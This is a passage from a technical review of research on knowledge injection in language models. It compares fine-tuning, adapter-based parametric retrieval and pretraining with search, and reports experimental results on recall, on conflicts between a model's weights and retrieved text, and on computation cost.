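Storing updates in separate modules makes them easier to remove. *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* keeps the added knowledge in modules outside the base model, so developers can update each one independently. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes parametric RAG, which turns retrieved documents into LoRA adapters. If each document has its own adapter, deleting the adapter removes what the model learned from that document. But the system then has to search for the right adapter, so it can make the retrieval errors that training was supposed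 to avoid.

Citation is difficult for a similar reason. RING writes out a title and a passage from memory before it answers, and Xu and colleagues warn that the model may shorten, paraphrase or distort the original. A reader who needs to check the answer therefore still needs the real document. A program could look up the recalled title and compare the passage with the original, but the organisation would then still have to keep a searchable collection.

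### What training with documents in the prompt does to recall

Developers who expect a model to use retrieval may train it with relevant documents in its prompt. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that this makes the model worse at answering without such documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents. Depending on the run, none, four or all eight were from the question's own field, and the rest were from other fields.

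Models trained with a larger number of relevant documents in the prompt did better on new questions when the test prompt contained supporting text, but worse when it contained no documents. To check whether they were just unused to prompts without documents, the researchers also tested every model with eight irrelevant ones. Models trained with eight relevant documents were still 3.7 to 7.5 points less accurate than those trained with none.

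This resembles the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues described. Uzunoglu and colleagues express the idea as an inequality. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for a model with k tokens of context to keep its average error at or below ρ. If m is larger than k, then

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ),

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra tokens. This proves that the weights can get by with less information, though not that training will leave them with less.

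When the prompt included relevant documents, the training updates shifted from the feed-forward layers towards the attention layers, which move information around the text. Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained each type of layer alone. The models did better without documents when only the feed-forward layers were trained, and better with supporting documents when only the attention layers were, though the latter also made them easier to mislead.

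A related effect appeared in pretraining on long books. As the model saw longer stretches of text at once, its accuracy on closed-book multiple-choice questions rose until about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Long stretches built from unrelated pieces produced neither the gain nor the loss in how well the model predicted text, so length alone wasn't responsible. Those models had at most 750 million weights, and the best length could be different for larger ones. The fine-tuning experiment also tested general knowledge of a field, not memory of particular documents, so the loss in knowledge incorporation could be larger or smaller.

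### Models trained to search from the start

A model that will always have a search tool may not need to remember as much. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to pretraining. A small model inserted search queries into ordinary web pages wherever outside information might help to predict what came next. In a sentence about the original title of Dante's masterwork, for example, the query would come just before the title. A program ran each query on an index of 134 million web documents and inserted the results. The new model trained on the original text and the queries, but the loss excluded the results, so the model learned to use them without learning to reproduce them.

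On eight sets of factual questions, the 3.3-billion-weight search model averaged 32.0% with search, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary model that had used the same amount of computation. Most of this advantage disappeared after both models trained on conversations with many searches, when the scores were 39.4% and 36.9%. When both used queries written by a stronger model, the ordinary one scored higher at this size, but the search model still led at the two smaller sizes.

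The search models were worse at answering from their weights. One likely reason is that queries and results took up part of the training budget. The 3.3-billion-weight search model processed 64 billion tokens of original text, while the ordinary model processed 99.8 billion.

Another experiment points to the effect that Uzunoglu and colleagues describe. Ponkshe and colleagues trained a model with 360 million weights on ideal search results, which always contained the fact that came next. Its perplexity on new text without search results was 10.17, compared with 7.96 for the model trained on real search results and 7.57 for an ordinary model. Models predicted worse without search results when the results they had trained with revealed more of the upcoming text.

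### When the weights and the retrieved text disagree

Retrieval can correct an outdated fact only if the model follows the passage over its own memory. *FineTuneBench* (2024) notes that models don't reliably do so. Training can make them follow the passage more, and Ponkshe and colleagues measured this effect using 1,000 facts from the training data. They edited the supporting passages to give false values, for example by moving Albert Einstein's birth from 1879 to 1889. After the conversation training, the 3.3-billion-weight search model typically gave the false value about 2.5 times the probability of the true one when shown the edited passage, compared with about 1.8 times for the ordinary model.

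Deferring to the passage in the prompt helps when the passage is right and the weights are out of date, but it hurts when the passage is wrong. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment, models trained with relevant documents gave wrong answers more often when the prompt supported one. Neither experiment trained the models to judge whether to trust the prompt or the weights more.

Better context use didn't clearly improve answers about current facts, either. After conversation training, and with search available to both, the search model scored 25.4% on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the ordinary model scored 24.2%. Both rarely rejected questions based on a false assumption, getting 3.2% and 5.6% right, respectively.

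Training a model on documents could make it harder to resolve disagreements between what it learned and what it looks up. Slocum and colleagues' models mostly held on to the false claims they had trained on. A company that trains a model on its manuals and later revises them should check that the model follows the new version when a search returns it.

### Using both

Ovadia and colleagues found that fine-tuning made a model's answers with retrieval less accurate, while Han and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 5.9 points on average (9.1% in relative terms). The training text probably explains much of the difference. When Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the original passages, its score with retrieval fell from 58.5% to 32.6%, so the training must have damaged its ability to use what it read. Han and colleagues' training mixture included answers with explanations and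 some general text, which would have helped preserve that ability.

Training may need less synthetic text when the model will also have retrieval. Bhushan and colleagues varied the number of generated questions in DKL, their method that trains on full documents plus a few questions. When the questions increased from half the documents' word count to four times it, DKL with retrieval improved by only 2.24%. PA-RAG, which relies on generated questions alone, improved by more than 10% over the same range.

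A system that combines training with retrieval needs computation for both the training and the longer prompts. It therefore always uses more computation than retrieval alone, and only the extra accuracy can justify it. On LongHealth, adding training to retrieval gave Llama about 41 more correct answers out of 400, which could easily justify the extra computation for medical records. On FinanceBench, it gave Qwen about two more out of 150.
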